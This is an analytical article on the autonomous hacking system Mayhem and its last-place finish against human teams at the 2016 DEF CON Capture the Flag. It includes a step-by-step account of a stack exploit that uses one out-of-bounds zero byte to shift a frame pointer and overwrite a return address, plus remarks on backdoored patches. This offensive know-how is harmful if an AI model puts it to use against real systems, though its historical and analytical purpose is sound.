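# Mayhem against human teams at the 2016 DEF CON Capture the Flag

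## The game and the machine that entered it

Fourteen human teams and one computer program, Mayhem, played the final of the DEF CON Capture the Flag from 5 to 7 August 2016 at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas. The hacking competition draws some of the best teams in the world. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, had won an all-machine tournament the day before the final began. It finished last with 72,047 points, while the winners scored 113,555, according to *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) by the organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate.

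### Capture the Flag, with people and without

In computer security a flag is a piece of secret data, and capturing it means getting it out of a computer that somebody else is defending. Many Capture the Flag (CTF) contests are simply sets of puzzles. The DEF CON final has traditionally been an attack-defence game instead: every team runs identical copies of the same few network programs, in which the organisers have hidden security flaws. Teams look for the flaws, repair their own copies, and use what they have learned to steal flags from everybody else's. (The easiest defence would be to switch the program off. So the organisers also keep sending it ordinary requests, and a team whose program doesn't answer them properly loses points.)

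DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) in 2013 to see this game played without human help. The contestants were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, exploit and patch software flaws on their own. A qualifier in June 2015 cut the field to seven, and the final took place on 4 August 2016. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds in the final, played over a little more than nine hours. The machines stood on a stage with no connection to any outside network, and their makers could only watch.

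Mayhem won with 270,042 points, and DARPA (2016) confirmed the result and the $2 million prize after an overnight audit. But Mayhem had been offline for most of the second half of the game and captured its last flag in round 49. The best source on the outage is Phrack's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), in which Shellphish, the rival team behind the third-placed machine, analyzed the data. ForAllSecure's engineers noticed that their system had stopped responding and asked for a reboot. DARPA checked its own equipment, found nothing wrong and refused, on the grounds that a fully autonomous system has to be allowed to fail. Vamosi collects the engineers' theories about the cause in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, an episode of ForAllSecure's own podcast. The most likely seems to be that data came in faster than Mayhem could process it, until it was submitting work for rounds that were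 already over.

A program's points in each round depended on whether it still worked, whether anybody had exploited it, and how many rivals its team had exploited. An untouched program that nobody attacked did well on the first two counts, whereas a patch took the program down for a round. In *the only winning move*, Fuzyll (2016) calculated from DARPA's raw data that a machine that sat idle all day would have scored 258,500 points and come third. (Shellphish estimated 255,678, also good for third.) Mayhem beat this hypothetical machine by 11,542 points. It had built up that entire margin by round 37, and over the next 58 rounds it scored slightly less than the idle machine would have. A broken machine could therefore still score well, but Mayhem had earned its lead. By round 49 it had exploited ten challenges, and no rival had exploited more than six.

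### From a binary to an exploit

Mayhem started as research at Carnegie Mellon University. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) describes an early version. The main source for the version that played in Las Vegas is David Brumley's *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018). Brumley runs ForAllSecure, which built Mayhem, so this is the maker's own account, though Shellphish describes the bug-hunting part of its own machine in much the same terms.

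Mayhem is given a challenge binary, a compiled program with hidden flaws and no source code. It first translates the machine code into an intermediate language that analysis tools can work on, then looks for bugs by two quite different methods.

Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs and waiting for one to crash it. This is fast, but it relies on guesswork. If the program continues only when four particular bytes of the input have one exact value, a fuzzer that tries random bytes has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing that check on each try.

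Symbolic execution treats the input as a set of unknowns. Whenever the program reaches a branch that depends on the input, the analysis splits in two. If *f* is the formula an input must satisfy to reach the branch, and *e* is the condition the program tests there, then inputs that go one way satisfy *f* ∧ *e* (both hold) and inputs that go the other way satisfy *f* ∧ ¬*e* (*f* holds and *e* doesn't). A constraint solver, a program that finds values to fit such formulas, then works out the bytes. It solves the four-byte check easily. But every branch can double the number of paths, so the analysis eventually runs out of memory. The 2012 version kept splitting until it hit a memory limit, then saved the unfinished paths as checkpoints to resume later.

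Mayhem ran symbolic execution and fuzzing in a loop. The symbolic executor would get past a hard check into a promising part of the code, and the fuzzer would continue testing from there. Brumley reports that fuzzing made 67% of the final bug finds and symbolic execution 33%. These figures understate symbolic execution's contribution because they credit only the method that produced the crash, and the fuzzer often reached the right code only because the symbolic executor had already got past the check.

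To score, a machine had to do more than crash a program. It had to produce a proof of vulnerability, an exploit in a fixed format that showed either control of the processor or a memory leak. *Rise of the Machines* (宋, 2016), a set of slides by a member of the team that came second in the human final, explains how control was checked. The exploit specified 20 bits that it could control in the instruction pointer (the register that tells the processor where to go next) and in one other register. The scoring system then picked values for those bits, and the program had to crash with exactly those values in place. To show a leak, the exploit had to return four bytes from a page of memory that the system had filled with random values.

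Mayhem's method of building exploits comes from its 2012 design. Cha and colleagues took the formula for reaching a bug, added the conditions for a takeover (the input must control the instruction pointer, and the attacker's code must run), and passed the combined formula to the solver. Any solution the solver finds is a working exploit by construction. Their exploits opened a command shell, which was useless in DARPA's format, so for the CGC the company's engineers wrote more software to turn Mayhem's output into exploits that the contest would accept.

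### Patching, and when not to

Mayhem used two kinds of patch for defence. Hardening rewrites the whole binary to add general protections, whether or not it has a known flaw; Brumley compares these protections to seatbelts. A targeted patch adds a safety check exactly where Mayhem has found a bug. Either kind can break the program or slow it down, so Mayhem began generating regression tests as soon as a binary came in. It replayed them on every candidate patch to check whether the program still behaved as before and how much the patch affected its speed and memory use.

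That left a range of patches with measured overhead, plus the option of using none of them. If a patch added more than 5% overhead, it could be better to keep running the buggy original, unless somebody seemed to be attacking it. Alex Rebert, who led the ForAllSecure team, told Vamosi that one sign of attack they used was a report that Mayhem's copy of a program had crashed. Another was how easily Mayhem itself had found the bug. If it took two seconds, other teams would probably find it too, so it was time to patch. Mayhem also sent its rivals inputs that crashed a program without exploiting it, to lure them into patches they didn't need. Mayhem itself patched only ten binaries in a final with 82 challenges, although being offline for half the game must have reduced that number.

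Mayhem used program analysis, not a language model. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) covers both Mayhem and the Shellphish machine under fuzzing and symbolic execution. Mayhem had no general knowledge of software and could look only for the classes of flaw that its programmers had specified.

### A human game on the machines' terms

In August 2015 Legitimate Business Syndicate, the group that ran the DEF CON contest, announced that the CGC winner would play in the next year's final. The human teams would have to play on a platform called DECREE, because the CGC teams were building their systems to attack and patch only programs written for it.

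DECREE is the operating system that DARPA had made for the CGC. On an ordinary system, a program can use hundreds of system calls, which are requests for services such as opening a file. DECREE has only seven: stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, allocate memory, free memory, and get random numbers. It has no files. Given the same starting conditions and the same input, a DECREE program does the same thing every time, which makes automated analysis much easier. Many in Shellphish thought this simplicity had made the contest feasible with 2016's technology.

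So the organisers moved the human final onto DECREE as well. They adopted the CGC's rules and gave every team the same programming interface that the CGC machines had used, with a web page on top for people. In earlier finals, each team had an account on a server that ran its programs, and it attacked the other teams directly over the network. In 2016, teams had no server and instead uploaded their proofs of vulnerability to a central scoring system, which ran them against the chosen opponents. The scoring system also ran the replacement binaries that teams uploaded, which were patched versions of their programs. Teams could also write firewall rules to block suspicious traffic, at the risk of blocking legitimate requests.

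The biggest change for the players was probably consensus evaluation, the rule that every team could download every other team's replacement binaries and firewall rules. A patch that relied on secrecy offered little protection, because rivals could take it apart and look for the hole it left. They could also use a good patch as their own, as several teams later did with Mayhem's. Eyre, a PPP player, told Vamosi in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?* that her team had to track the versions of about 15 teams at once to know which exploit to send to each.

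The organisers explained all this in advance with a worked example, in which a team called ShadyTel attacks a team called Milliways.

1. In round 16 ShadyTel uploads an exploit for one of the programs. It is unreliable, so the team asks for ten attempts per round.
2. From round 17 the scoring system runs it ten times a round against Milliways, mixed in with ordinary test traffic. If an attempt succeeds, ShadyTel gains points and Milliways loses some.
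3. Milliways receives a copy of the traffic to its own programs. Ten attempts a round are hard to miss, and the team confirms the flaw, writes a patch and uploads it in round 20.
4. In round 21 the program counts as down. Milliways fails every availability test, by design, but exploits against it fail too. The patch is now public, and ShadyTel downloads it, as does a third team, the Psychoholics.
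5. In round 22 the patched program is in play and passes its tests.

The Psychoholics have already patched the flaw, but they see that the Milliways patch is also smaller and faster. Efficiency counts towards the score and the rules don't forbid copying from another team's patch, so they add those improvements to their own.

### How the human teams got ready

Six of the fourteen human teams qualified through other competitions, including the previous year's DEF CON final, and the other eight through an online qualifier in May 2016. PPP solved every challenge in that qualifier with almost six hours to spare.

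The qualifier also served as a rehearsal. Trail of Bits' *2000 cuts with Binary Ninja* (2016), a player's write-up on a security firm's blog, reports that a third of the challenges were DECREE programs, several of which required CGC-style proofs of vulnerability. Three of the challenges came with 334, 666 and 1,000 separate binaries, and a team had to be ready to crash whichever ones the server named. Nobody could do this by hand, but the binaries were nearly identical, each with a buffer that an attacker could overflow and a short check value that had to survive the overflow. The player solved all three challenges with one script that read the buffer size and check value from each file and used them to build a crashing input.

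Fuzyll objected in *CTF is Dead, Long Live CTF* as soon as the organisers announced, in August 2015, that the 2016 final would use DECREE. Until then, teams could not be sure what platform a final would use, so any specialised tools they built might be wasted. With a year's notice, Fuzyll argued, every serious team would have to build a cyber reasoning system or borrow parts of one, and the final might end up measuring tools more than players.

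The teams built tools. According to 宋, the second-placed team, b1o0p, had software to compare patched binaries with the originals, modify executables, search and replay recorded traffic, and report changes on the organisers' server in the team's chat. PPP, Shellphish and binja each had a binary recompiler, which rebuilds a program from its machine code. PPP also wrote a small fuzzing system, which Eyre described as similar to Mayhem but less extensive. One team brought its whole CGC machine and played as a hybrid of people and software. Vamosi doesn't name the team but says it finished tenth, which was Shellphish's place.

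PPP had another advantage because it shared members with ForAllSecure, the company that made Mayhem. One of them was PPP's captain, Tyler, who had worked on the company's CGC entry for two years. Tyler said he knew all the intricacies of the platform before the human game began.

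## The scores and the reasons Mayhem finished last

PPP won by a wide margin, and most of the other teams finished close together. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016) published the final scores below, and CTFtime, a site that records hacking competition results, lists the same totals.

| Place | Team | Points | Lead over Mayhem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPP | 113,555 | 41,508 |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 | 26,844 |
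| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 | 25,421 |
| 4 | HITCON | 93,539 | 21,492 |
| 5 | KaisHack GoN | 91,331 | 19,284 |
| 6 | LC↯BC | 84,412 | 12,365 |
| 7 | Eat Sleep Pwn Repeat | 80,859 | 8,812 |
| 8 | binja | 80,812 | 8,765 |
| 9 | pasten | 78,518 | 6,471 |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 | 5,997 |
| 11 | 9447 | 77,722 | 5,675 |
| 12 | Dragon Sector | 75,320 | 3,273 |
| 13 | !SpamAndHex | 73,993 | 1,946 |
| 14 | 侍 (Samurai) | 73,368 | 1,321 |
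| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 | – |

Mayhem scored 63% as many points as PPP and 89% as many as binja, the team in the middle of the table. PPP led second place by 14,664 points, which was more than the gap between sixth place and last. Samurai, the team just above Mayhem, finished 1,321 points (1.8%) ahead of it.

(ForAllSecure's podcast has other numbers. Vamosi gives PPP 133,000 points and Mayhem 73,000, with the next team only 300 ahead, and doesn't say where these figures come from. Brumley reprints the organisers' table.)

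The scores in the table come from a re-run of the game after the convention. At DEF CON, the organisers noticed that uploaded exploits were not running again in later rounds, although they had told some teams that they would. They called this their own error and published the corrected result. Legitimate Business Syndicate's retrospective on its contests, *Finals* (2017), explains that the group liked being able to rescore offline because teams can't work around a scoring fault and shouldn't lose points for it. The correction presumably helped teams that had uploaded a good exploit once and left it to run, but its effect on Mayhem is unclear.

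Mayhem finished last, but the organisers wrote that it pulled ahead of human teams "many times throughout the game". Alex Rebert of ForAllSecure remembers it being second or third from last during the main part of the contest, and Brumley writes that it was beating some teams on two of the three days. The organisers usually showed full scores on Friday, only the rankings on Saturday and nothing on Sunday. If they did the same in 2016, Brumley's two days may be the two when the rankings were visible, and those rankings came from the faulty first run. The organisers' statement is better evidence because they had the data from both runs and had no product to sell.

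### What a point was worth

In the CGC, every program earned each team a score in each round:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability runs from 0 to 1 and is the lower of two scores, one for whether the program still works and one for how much a patch has slowed or bloated it. Security is 2 if no rival exploited the team's copy in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation starts at 1 and rises with the share of rivals that the team's exploit hits, reaching 2 if it hits them all.

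Suppose a team's patch costs it 5% of availability, nobody exploits the patched program, and the team's own exploit works on three of its six rivals. The team earns 100 × 0.95 × 2 × 1.5 = 285 points for that program. A team that neither patches nor exploits the same program gets 200 points if nobody exploits its copy and 100 if somebody does.

A team scores zero in the round of downtime after a new patch. Against an active attacker this is a small loss, because the team gives up 100 points once and can then gain up to 100 in every later round. With no attacker, the team gives up 200 points and never gets them back. Shellphish's machine patched almost everything, and the team estimated in Phrack that it lost around 17,000 points to the downtime.

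The 2016 DEF CON final probably used the CGC formula or something very close to it. In the rules it posted before the match, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016) promised the CGC's game format and said that teams would be graded on security, availability and efficiency, but it gave no equation. 宋 compares contest formats in a table that puts both 2016 finals in one column and distinguishes them only by the number of programs. In their retrospective, the organisers describe a different system for 2015 and 2017, in which teams stole virtual flags from each other's piles, but they leave out 2016.

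If it did, an exploit that worked on seven of a team's 14 rivals would add 100 points a round on a program that the team was keeping safe. Mayhem's 1,321-point deficit to Samurai would then equal about 13 rounds of one such exploit, and its deficit to PPP about 415 rounds.

### The team that did nothing

Under this formula a team can score many points without doing anything, which is how an idle machine could have come third in the CGC. The two estimates of its score are about 2,800 points apart, probably because they treat attacks differently. Fuzyll halved the idle machine's points on a program only in rounds when an exploit succeeded against somebody, while Shellphish halved them in every round after the first success. Both estimates may be somewhat too high, because some exploits that never scored against rivals who had all patched might have worked on an unpatched machine.

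Either way, five of the seven finalists scored less than a machine that did nothing would have. Fuzyll also calculated that a perfect machine would have scored 568,800 points. Mayhem got 47% of that, and an idle machine would have got 45%.

Mayhem scored 63% of PPP's total at DEF CON, but both totals include points that any team would have received for leaving its programs alone. Only the remaining points can reflect the difference in skill, so the 63% doesn't measure how well Mayhem hacked compared with PPP.

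The organisers' *DEF CON Capture the Flag 2016* (Legitimate Business Syndicate, 2016) offers a torrent of the data needed to work out how large that part was, but nobody seems to have published the score an idle team would have got in the human final. The formula, if it applied, gives only a low minimum. An idle team earns at least 100 points where a perfect one earns 400, so it would have had at least a quarter of PPP's total, or about 28,400 points. The real figure could be much higher, and might even exceed Mayhem's score.

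Small gaps are also hard to read because the measurements were noisy. Shellphish compared the availability marks that the CGC machines received in a program's first round, before anybody could have patched it. The marks should have been identical, but the luckiest team averaged 1.6 percentage points more than the unluckiest. Swapping the luck of those two teams would make up a 3.2% difference in score. Noise of that size at DEF CON could have lifted Mayhem past 14th place and 13th, though not 12th. (The DEF CON scoring system was separate software, so its noise may have been larger or smaller.)

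### A few very hard programs

Tyler, the PPP captain who had also worked on Mayhem, told Vamosi that the CGC programs ranged from easy to perhaps slightly hard, while the DEF CON final had at most a dozen programs, all very hard. 宋 counts eight programs in the final and 82 in the CGC. The organisers wanted programs for the finals to be hard both to attack and to defend, ideally with several unrelated flaws in each.

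This took away much of Mayhem's advantage. In the CGC, a program could leave the game after ten rounds, roughly an hour, and as many as 30 could be in play at once. Those conditions suit a machine that works on all of them in parallel and takes the easy ones. At DEF CON, a team of people could spend a day on a single program.

Mayhem exploited 11 of the 82 programs in the CGC. At that rate, it would have exploited about one of the eight at DEF CON, or about two if the rate is doubled because Mayhem was offline for half of the CGC. Both estimates assume that DEF CON's programs were no harder than the CGC's.

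Mayhem was reported at the time to have solved seven of the eight. 宋 doubted it, pointing out that one program often contains several flaws, so a team that has found one may be far from finished. But 宋 couldn't check by taking Mayhem's files apart, because they had all been through a recompiler.

### An untested server

DARPA was so worried about leaks that it did not share the CGC's game server with the organisers of the DEF CON final. According to Tyler, the organisers had to write their own, which was supposed to offer the same interface. Nobody had a proper chance to test it with Mayhem before the game.

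Even in the CGC, the machines had played on a server their makers barely knew. In *Mechanical Phish*, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), who built Shellphish's machine, report that DARPA gave the teams a partial simulator that could start a game but couldn't evaluate exploits, test patches, generate traffic or calculate scores. For everything else, the teams had unannounced practice sessions with the real server, each lasting about 30 minutes, or five rounds. These were long enough to check that a machine could connect and play, but too short to find problems that appear only after many rounds.

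The DEF CON organisers pointed the human teams to the same simulator, but relying on it was much less of a problem for them. If the real server behaved differently, they could read the output, work out what had changed and adjust their tools. Mayhem's makers had built it for a server that followed DARPA's specification.

### Traffic with the names swapped

The only difference anyone has described in detail concerned the network traffic records each team received. A team can analyze a recorded attack and turn it into its own exploit, and Rebert said that many of the exploits people get come from reading other teams' packets. Ordinary requests also help because they show what kind of input a program expects, which Tyler thought was especially important with harder programs.

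The DEF CON server reversed the sender and recipient labels in its traffic records. When PPP attacked Mayhem, the record showed Mayhem sending an exploit to PPP. Human players noticed that this made no sense and swapped the labels back. Mayhem had no routine for detecting errors in the format of its input, so it could not use any of the traffic.

宋 confirms the problem from a rival team's side, which is useful because the rest of the testimony comes from people connected with ForAllSecure. The slides mention a mismatch between the two platforms and faulty traffic on the first two days, and 宋 regrets that there was no fair contest.

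### People on Mayhem's team

During the CGC, DARPA had refused to allow even a reboot of Mayhem. The DEF CON organisers relaxed that rule and allowed people on Mayhem's team. Rebert said they were mostly just sitting there to make sure the system ran smoothly, but he also spent much of one night changing Mayhem so that it could analyze the reversed traffic. Mayhem then found a few more crashes, which Rebert considered significant, and he concluded that it was valuable to have people in the loop.

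DARPA (2016) had announced the entry as "full automation", and the organisers congratulated Mayhem as the first autonomous system to play in the contest. This seems right for the hacking itself, since no account mentions a person finding a bug or writing an exploit for Mayhem. However, only the people who built Mayhem have described the help it received.

It is too strong as a description of the whole three days. In the CGC's qualifier, as Shoshitaishvili and colleagues explain, people could watch their machines and restart them but could not use any knowledge of the programs under attack. Rebert's repair went beyond a restart because he changed the software, but he apparently gave Mayhem no hints about the programs. Mayhem finished 15th as an autonomous hacking system that people maintained, and without them its traffic analysis would still have been broken when the game ended.

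### From a crash to an exploit

Working traffic records would have given Mayhem more crashes to start from. But Ned Williamson, who like Tyler belonged to both the CGC team and PPP, explained to Vamosi that turning a crash into control of the program is a separate problem from finding an input that causes the crash. A bug that lets an attacker write one wrong byte may crash the program every time without giving any obvious way to control the two registers needed to prove a takeover.

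The research version of Mayhem found far more bugs than it exploited. Brumley reports a study in which it examined 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, for about five minutes each. It found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that opened a command shell, fewer than two for every hundred bugs. Many of those bugs were probably not exploitable by anybody. In the CGC, Shellphish's machine found crashes that it classified as exploitable in more than 40 programs but generated only 15 exploits, partly because of ordinary software errors in the machine.

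Williamson's standard example of the difficulty is address randomisation, a defence that moves a program's memory around so that an attacker doesn't know which address to aim at. Attackers usually get past it with two bugs, one that leaks an address and another that uses it, but somebody has to teach a machine to combine bugs this way. The example fits ordinary computers better than this contest because, according to 宋, DECREE switched off address randomisation and the protection that stops a program from running code placed on its stack. Attackers at DEF CON would have met such defences only where a rival's patch had added them.

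Brumley also points out that a machine needs a definition of what counts as a bug. Crashes are easy to detect, but a program can leak secret memory without crashing, and a fuzzer that looks only for crashes will miss the leak unless somebody has written a separate check. One of the DEF CON programs, LEGIT_00004, had such a leak as its intended flaw, and Security Boulevard's *Case Study* (2016) reports that its author didn't expect Mayhem to find it. Mayhem broke into the program through a different bug. Brumley's other example is timing attacks, in which the time a program takes to answer reveals something about a secret. People can invent a new class of attack like that during a game, but Mayhem couldn't use one until a programmer added it.

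### How much each cause explains

The technical faults could easily explain why Mayhem finished 15th rather than 14th or 13th. If the scoring worked as it did in the CGC, running one decent exploit for 13 more rounds would have closed the gap to Samurai. Mayhem had no usable traffic for about two days, and copying a single rival's attack in that time might have been enough.

Mayhem's traffic problems are a much weaker explanation for the 41,508 points between it and PPP. Shellphish's machine had a similar problem in the CGC, where a bug limited it to the traffic from the first 15 rounds, and it still captured more flags than any other machine. The problem probably hurt Mayhem more at DEF CON, where the programs were harder and traffic was therefore more useful. But making up even the 8,765 points to binja, in the middle of the table, would have taken the equivalent of 11 rounds with working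 exploits for all eight programs, and there is little sign that Mayhem was close to that. Mike Walker, who ran the CGC for DARPA, said before the game that any finish other than last would be shocking, and he could not have known about the swapped labels.

Most of the gap between Mayhem and the top teams therefore probably comes from the programs themselves. It is hard to separate their difficulty from Mayhem's limits, since a program was hard for Mayhem largely because it had kinds of flaws, or required combinations of steps, that nobody had programmed Mayhem to handle. Tyler mentions other differences between the two servers but doesn't describe them, so their effect can't be judged. Williamson, who knew both the machine and the winning team, blamed mainly small misconfigurations, and told Vamosi that he still didn't know how Mayhem would have done on equal terms.

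## What Mayhem did that human players did not

Mayhem exploited at least one flaw that PPP's players had apparently also found but hadn't managed to exploit. The flaw was in LEGIT_00004, a small file system that exists only in memory and takes typed commands such as "list" and "copy". ForAllSecure's blog post explaining the exploit quotes source code that the program's author sent the company after the contest, but during the game Mayhem had only the compiled binary.

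### One zero byte

The stack is the part of memory where a program keeps temporary data for the functions it is running. When one function calls another, the processor puts a return address on the stack so that it can continue from the right place in the first function afterwards. An attacker who can change a return address can choose what the program runs next.

A function also has to find its own variables. In LEGIT_00004, the main function located each variable by its distance from a fixed address, which it kept in a register called the frame pointer. When the main function called the copy function, the copy function saved the frame pointer's value on the stack and restored it before returning.

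The stack grows downward, so newer functions use lower addresses. But a program fills a buffer (a block of memory set aside for data) upward, so data written past the end of a buffer overwrites older data, which can include saved frame pointers and return addresses.

LEGIT_00004's main function reads each command into a 1,024-byte buffer. For a copy command, it passes the rest of the line to the copy function, which puts the first filename into a separate 20-byte buffer. To guard against long names, the copy function stops storing characters after the twentieth, but it keeps counting them. When the name ends, the function writes a zero byte, the usual marker for the end of text, at the position the count has reached. A name of 20 characters puts the zero just past the end of the buffer, and a longer name puts it further away.

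An attacker can therefore choose where the byte goes, within about a thousand bytes, but its value is always zero. Mayhem's exploit used a filename of the right length to put the zero on the saved frame pointer, which was 0xbaaaaff4. Each pair of hexadecimal digits after the 0x is one byte. The processor stores the last pair first, so the zero replaced f4 and left the other three bytes unchanged. When the copy function finished, it restored 0xbaaaaf00, which was 244 bytes too low.

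The main function's command buffer was located 2,896 bytes below the frame pointer, so the buffer's address also dropped by 244. This mattered as soon as the program called getline, which reads the next command, because getline's own return address was on the stack.

| | Normally | After the zero byte |
|---|---|---|
| Frame pointer | 0xbaaaaff4 | 0xbaaaaf00 |
| Start of the command buffer | 0xbaaaa4a4 | 0xbaaaa3b0 |
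| Location of getline's return address | 0xbaaaa408 | 0xbaaaa408 |
| Buffer's position relative to the return address | 156 bytes above | 88 bytes below |

Normally the command buffer starts above getline's return address, and since getline writes upward, input can't reach that address. After the shift, the buffer starts 88 bytes below the return address. The attacker sends a second line with 88 bytes of filler followed by an address of their choice. The chosen address replaces the return address, and the processor jumps there when getline finishes.

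The exploit depended on luck. Mayhem overwrote a byte with zero, which moved the buffer by the byte's original value. The buffer had to move at least 156 bytes, and it moved 244 because the byte happened to be f4 (244). If the byte had been below 9c (156), the buffer would have stayed above the return address. Because DECREE didn't randomise addresses, a distance that worked once would work again.

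### An hour and three quarters

ForAllSecure took the times below from its own database.

| Time (UTC) | Since release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10:25 | – | The organisers release LEGIT_00004 in round 65 |
| 14:32:28 | 22 min 3 s | Mayhem finds its first crash |
| 14:35:00 | 24 min 35 s | Mayhem finds a crash on a return instruction |
| 15:55:26 | 1 h 45 min 1 s | Mayhem finds a crash that it can turn into an exploit |

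Mayhem found a promising crash in less than 25 minutes but took another 80 to find one it could use. A crash on a return instruction is promising because it suggests that something has damaged a return address. To score, Mayhem had to set both the return address and a register to chosen values. The post doesn't explain the delay. Mayhem may have been using a technique Brumley mentions called crash exploration, which searches around a known crash on the theory that a program with one bug probably has another nearby.

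Two years later Brumley told what seems to be the same story, about a line of code that PPP suspected but couldn't exploit, and wrote that Mayhem had done it "in a fraction of a second". That is inconsistent with the company's own log if he meant the whole job, but he may have meant only the last step. ForAllSecure puts the total at 1 hour 45 minutes, and the usable crash came after 1 hour 45 minutes and one second, so turning that crash into an exploit must have been quick. But PPP's difficulty was finding out how the zero byte could be used, and Mayhem took most of two hours to do the equivalent.

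That was still fast enough to be useful at DEF CON. In the CGC, where a program could leave the game after about an hour, the exploit might have come too late.

### What the human players made of the bug

A team that had found LEGIT_00004's intended flaw, the memory leak, could already score on the program without bothering with the zero byte. (A second flaw would still have been worth having, since it might work on rivals who had patched only the leak.)

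ForAllSecure wrote in its post that it had heard other teams noticed the zero byte but thought it too hard to use. PPP's players gave Vamosi fuller accounts on *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, and these don't quite agree. Tyler, the captain, said the team could crash the program by writing a zero out of bounds but didn't see how to use that to control two registers. He learned only afterwards that Mayhem had managed it.

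In Eyre's version, a teammate, George Hotz, who had become famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, found a bug and said it looked "really annoying to exploit". He was still working on it when PPP saw Mayhem use the same bug against them. Eyre doesn't name the program or mention a zero byte, but the podcast tells her story in the middle of Tyler's, so they are probably describing the same exploit.

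If so, Mayhem found a solution before Hotz did, and nobody can tell whether he would have found one an hour later. That is less impressive than solving a problem PPP could not solve, but still impressive against a player of his standing.

Brumley's explanation is that the exploit required reasoning about program branches and state so complicated that it "would far exceed human understanding". This seems too strong, since the finished exploit can be explained with only two lines of input and some subtraction. The hard part is finding it. A player who discovers the stray zero has about a thousand places to put it, most of which don't lead to an exploit. For each one, they would have to know what the program stores there, whether it will read that value again, and what would go wrong later if one byte of it were zero.

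The one that worked has no useful effect inside the copy function. The damage appears when the program reads its next command, and it is exploitable only because 244 is more than 156. Neither number is in the source code, because both depend on how the compiler laid out memory. A person can work them out with a debugger, but an experienced player looking at a single zero byte may reasonably decide the odds are poor and work on something else.

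Mayhem didn't need to judge in advance whether the bug was promising. Fuzzing could show which inputs crashed the program and where, and symbolic execution could show how each byte of input affected the registers. The compiler's layout was no harder for Mayhem to analyze than the rest of the binary. The exploit ended in an ordinary takeover of the instruction pointer, and only the route there was unusual.

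### Why other teams used Mayhem's patches

Human teams also copied Mayhem's patches. Consensus evaluation made this easy, and Legitimate Business Syndicate had told players that they could "just field" a rival's patched binary themselves. A team that copied a patch as soon as it appeared would be protected one round after the team that wrote it, and would not have to find or fix the flaw itself.

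Copying another team's patch is risky because that team may have added a backdoor, a hidden flaw that only it knows how to exploit. The copied patch would then fix one vulnerability but introduce another.

Tyler told Vamosi that PPP took Mayhem's patches "plenty of times" because they looked good and PPP knew they contained no backdoors. It knew this because some of its members had built Mayhem. He said they had decided against fielding a backdoored version in the CGC because they feared the backdoor would fail.

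Other teams copied Mayhem's patches too, according to Tyler, but they had less reason to feel safe. A machine could plant a backdoor, and 宋 lists backdoors among the things that Shellphish's automatic patching tool could add. The patches were also hard to check, because a recompiler like Mayhem's can change code throughout a file, and comparing the result with the original may not show which changes matter. Tyler says teams copied the patches because they could see what everyone else was running, and when one team adopted a Mayhem patch, others took that as a recommendation. Some may have trusted PPP's judgement without knowing its basis.

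PPP's choice is good evidence that the patches worked, since the team leading the contest had a lot to lose from a bad one. It is weaker evidence that Mayhem had found the bugs, because its hardening patches could be worth copying even if it had not located the flaw.

The CGC's scoring formula also gave Mayhem no points when other teams copied its patches, and a rival running one of those patches would be harder for Mayhem to attack.

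Teams' patches remained public at the DEF CON finals after the contest stopped using the machines' platform. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), by a player on the team that finished eighth of twelve, reports that teams could copy each other's patches and that some put backdoors in theirs to catch those who did. The player's team, Friendly Maltese Citizens, had no special tools for this and thought it would need to develop them to compete with the top teams. Mayhem's patches were attractive in 2016 partly because PPP could rule out such backdoors in them.

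### How many teams Mayhem hit

PPP is the only victim that any source names. Eyre remembers Mayhem scoring on "other teams" too, which she had never seen a machine do in a CTF, but she doesn't say which teams or how often. LEGIT_00004 is the only program with a detailed account of Mayhem's exploit. Williamson understood that the machine "solved some problems" and then had trouble with the exploits, which fits a small number better than the reported seven out of eight.

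The organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate, promised to release a torrent of the complete database from both the original game and the corrected re-run. That data should settle the question by showing which of Mayhem's exploits succeeded, in which rounds and against whom. Nobody seems to have published a count of these successes, so the firm minimum is one program and one human team.

An exploit that hit only PPP, the winning team, could have impressed PPP but would have added little to Mayhem's score. If the final used the CGC's formula, hitting one of 14 rivals would raise a team's score on a program from 200 to about 214 points a round, provided the team's own copy worked fully and nobody was exploiting it. PPP would lose at least 100 points in the same round if its copy had also been working fully and no other team was already exploiting it. Mayhem would have had to hit all 14 rivals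 to gain 200 points a round.

The technical account of LEGIT_00004 is fairly solid, because its addresses are consistent with one another and other people can test it against the program. The evidence about the human players is much weaker, consisting of what a few PPP players remembered in interviews on ForAllSecure's podcast and the company's hearsay about other teams. ForAllSecure also had a strong incentive to pick its machine's best moment, and its post gives the score as "Mayhem 1 – Humans 0".

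There is no matching list of programs that people exploited and Mayhem didn't, though the final scores suggest it would presumably be longer. LEGIT_00004 therefore shows that a machine of 2016 could beat expert players to an exploit, but not how often it would. Patch copying apparently happened more regularly, but it also involved a special circumstance, because the team that Tyler describes relying on the copied patches included people who had helped build Mayhem.

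## How the result was read, then and since

Few people who knew the game expected Mayhem to do well against human teams. When the organisers announced the match in August 2015, Fuzyll compared it with the contests between people and chess computers, as Mike Walker of DARPA had done since 2013. A hacking machine might have a bigger advantage than a chess computer because it doesn't have to wait its turn, and a fast enough one could in theory solve every program within seconds of the start. But human hackers, unlike chess players, also bring their own software. Fuzyll expected the organisers to write extremely hard programs and doubted that any machine was "that far ahead".

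On the morning of 5 August, in the press release in which DARPA confirmed Mayhem's CGC win, Walker predicted that Mayhem would finish last. He had once been on a team that qualified for the DEF CON final, which he called the human players' "home turf". He planned to watch the first few minutes, when he thought automation could have an advantage. The only exploit with a published timeline, LEGIT_00004, took an hour and three quarters, so it doesn't show such an advantage. Computerworld also reported low expectations for Mayhem, on the grounds that computers are faster at mundane tasks but people are probably better at strategy and intuition.

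### Victory and defeat in the press

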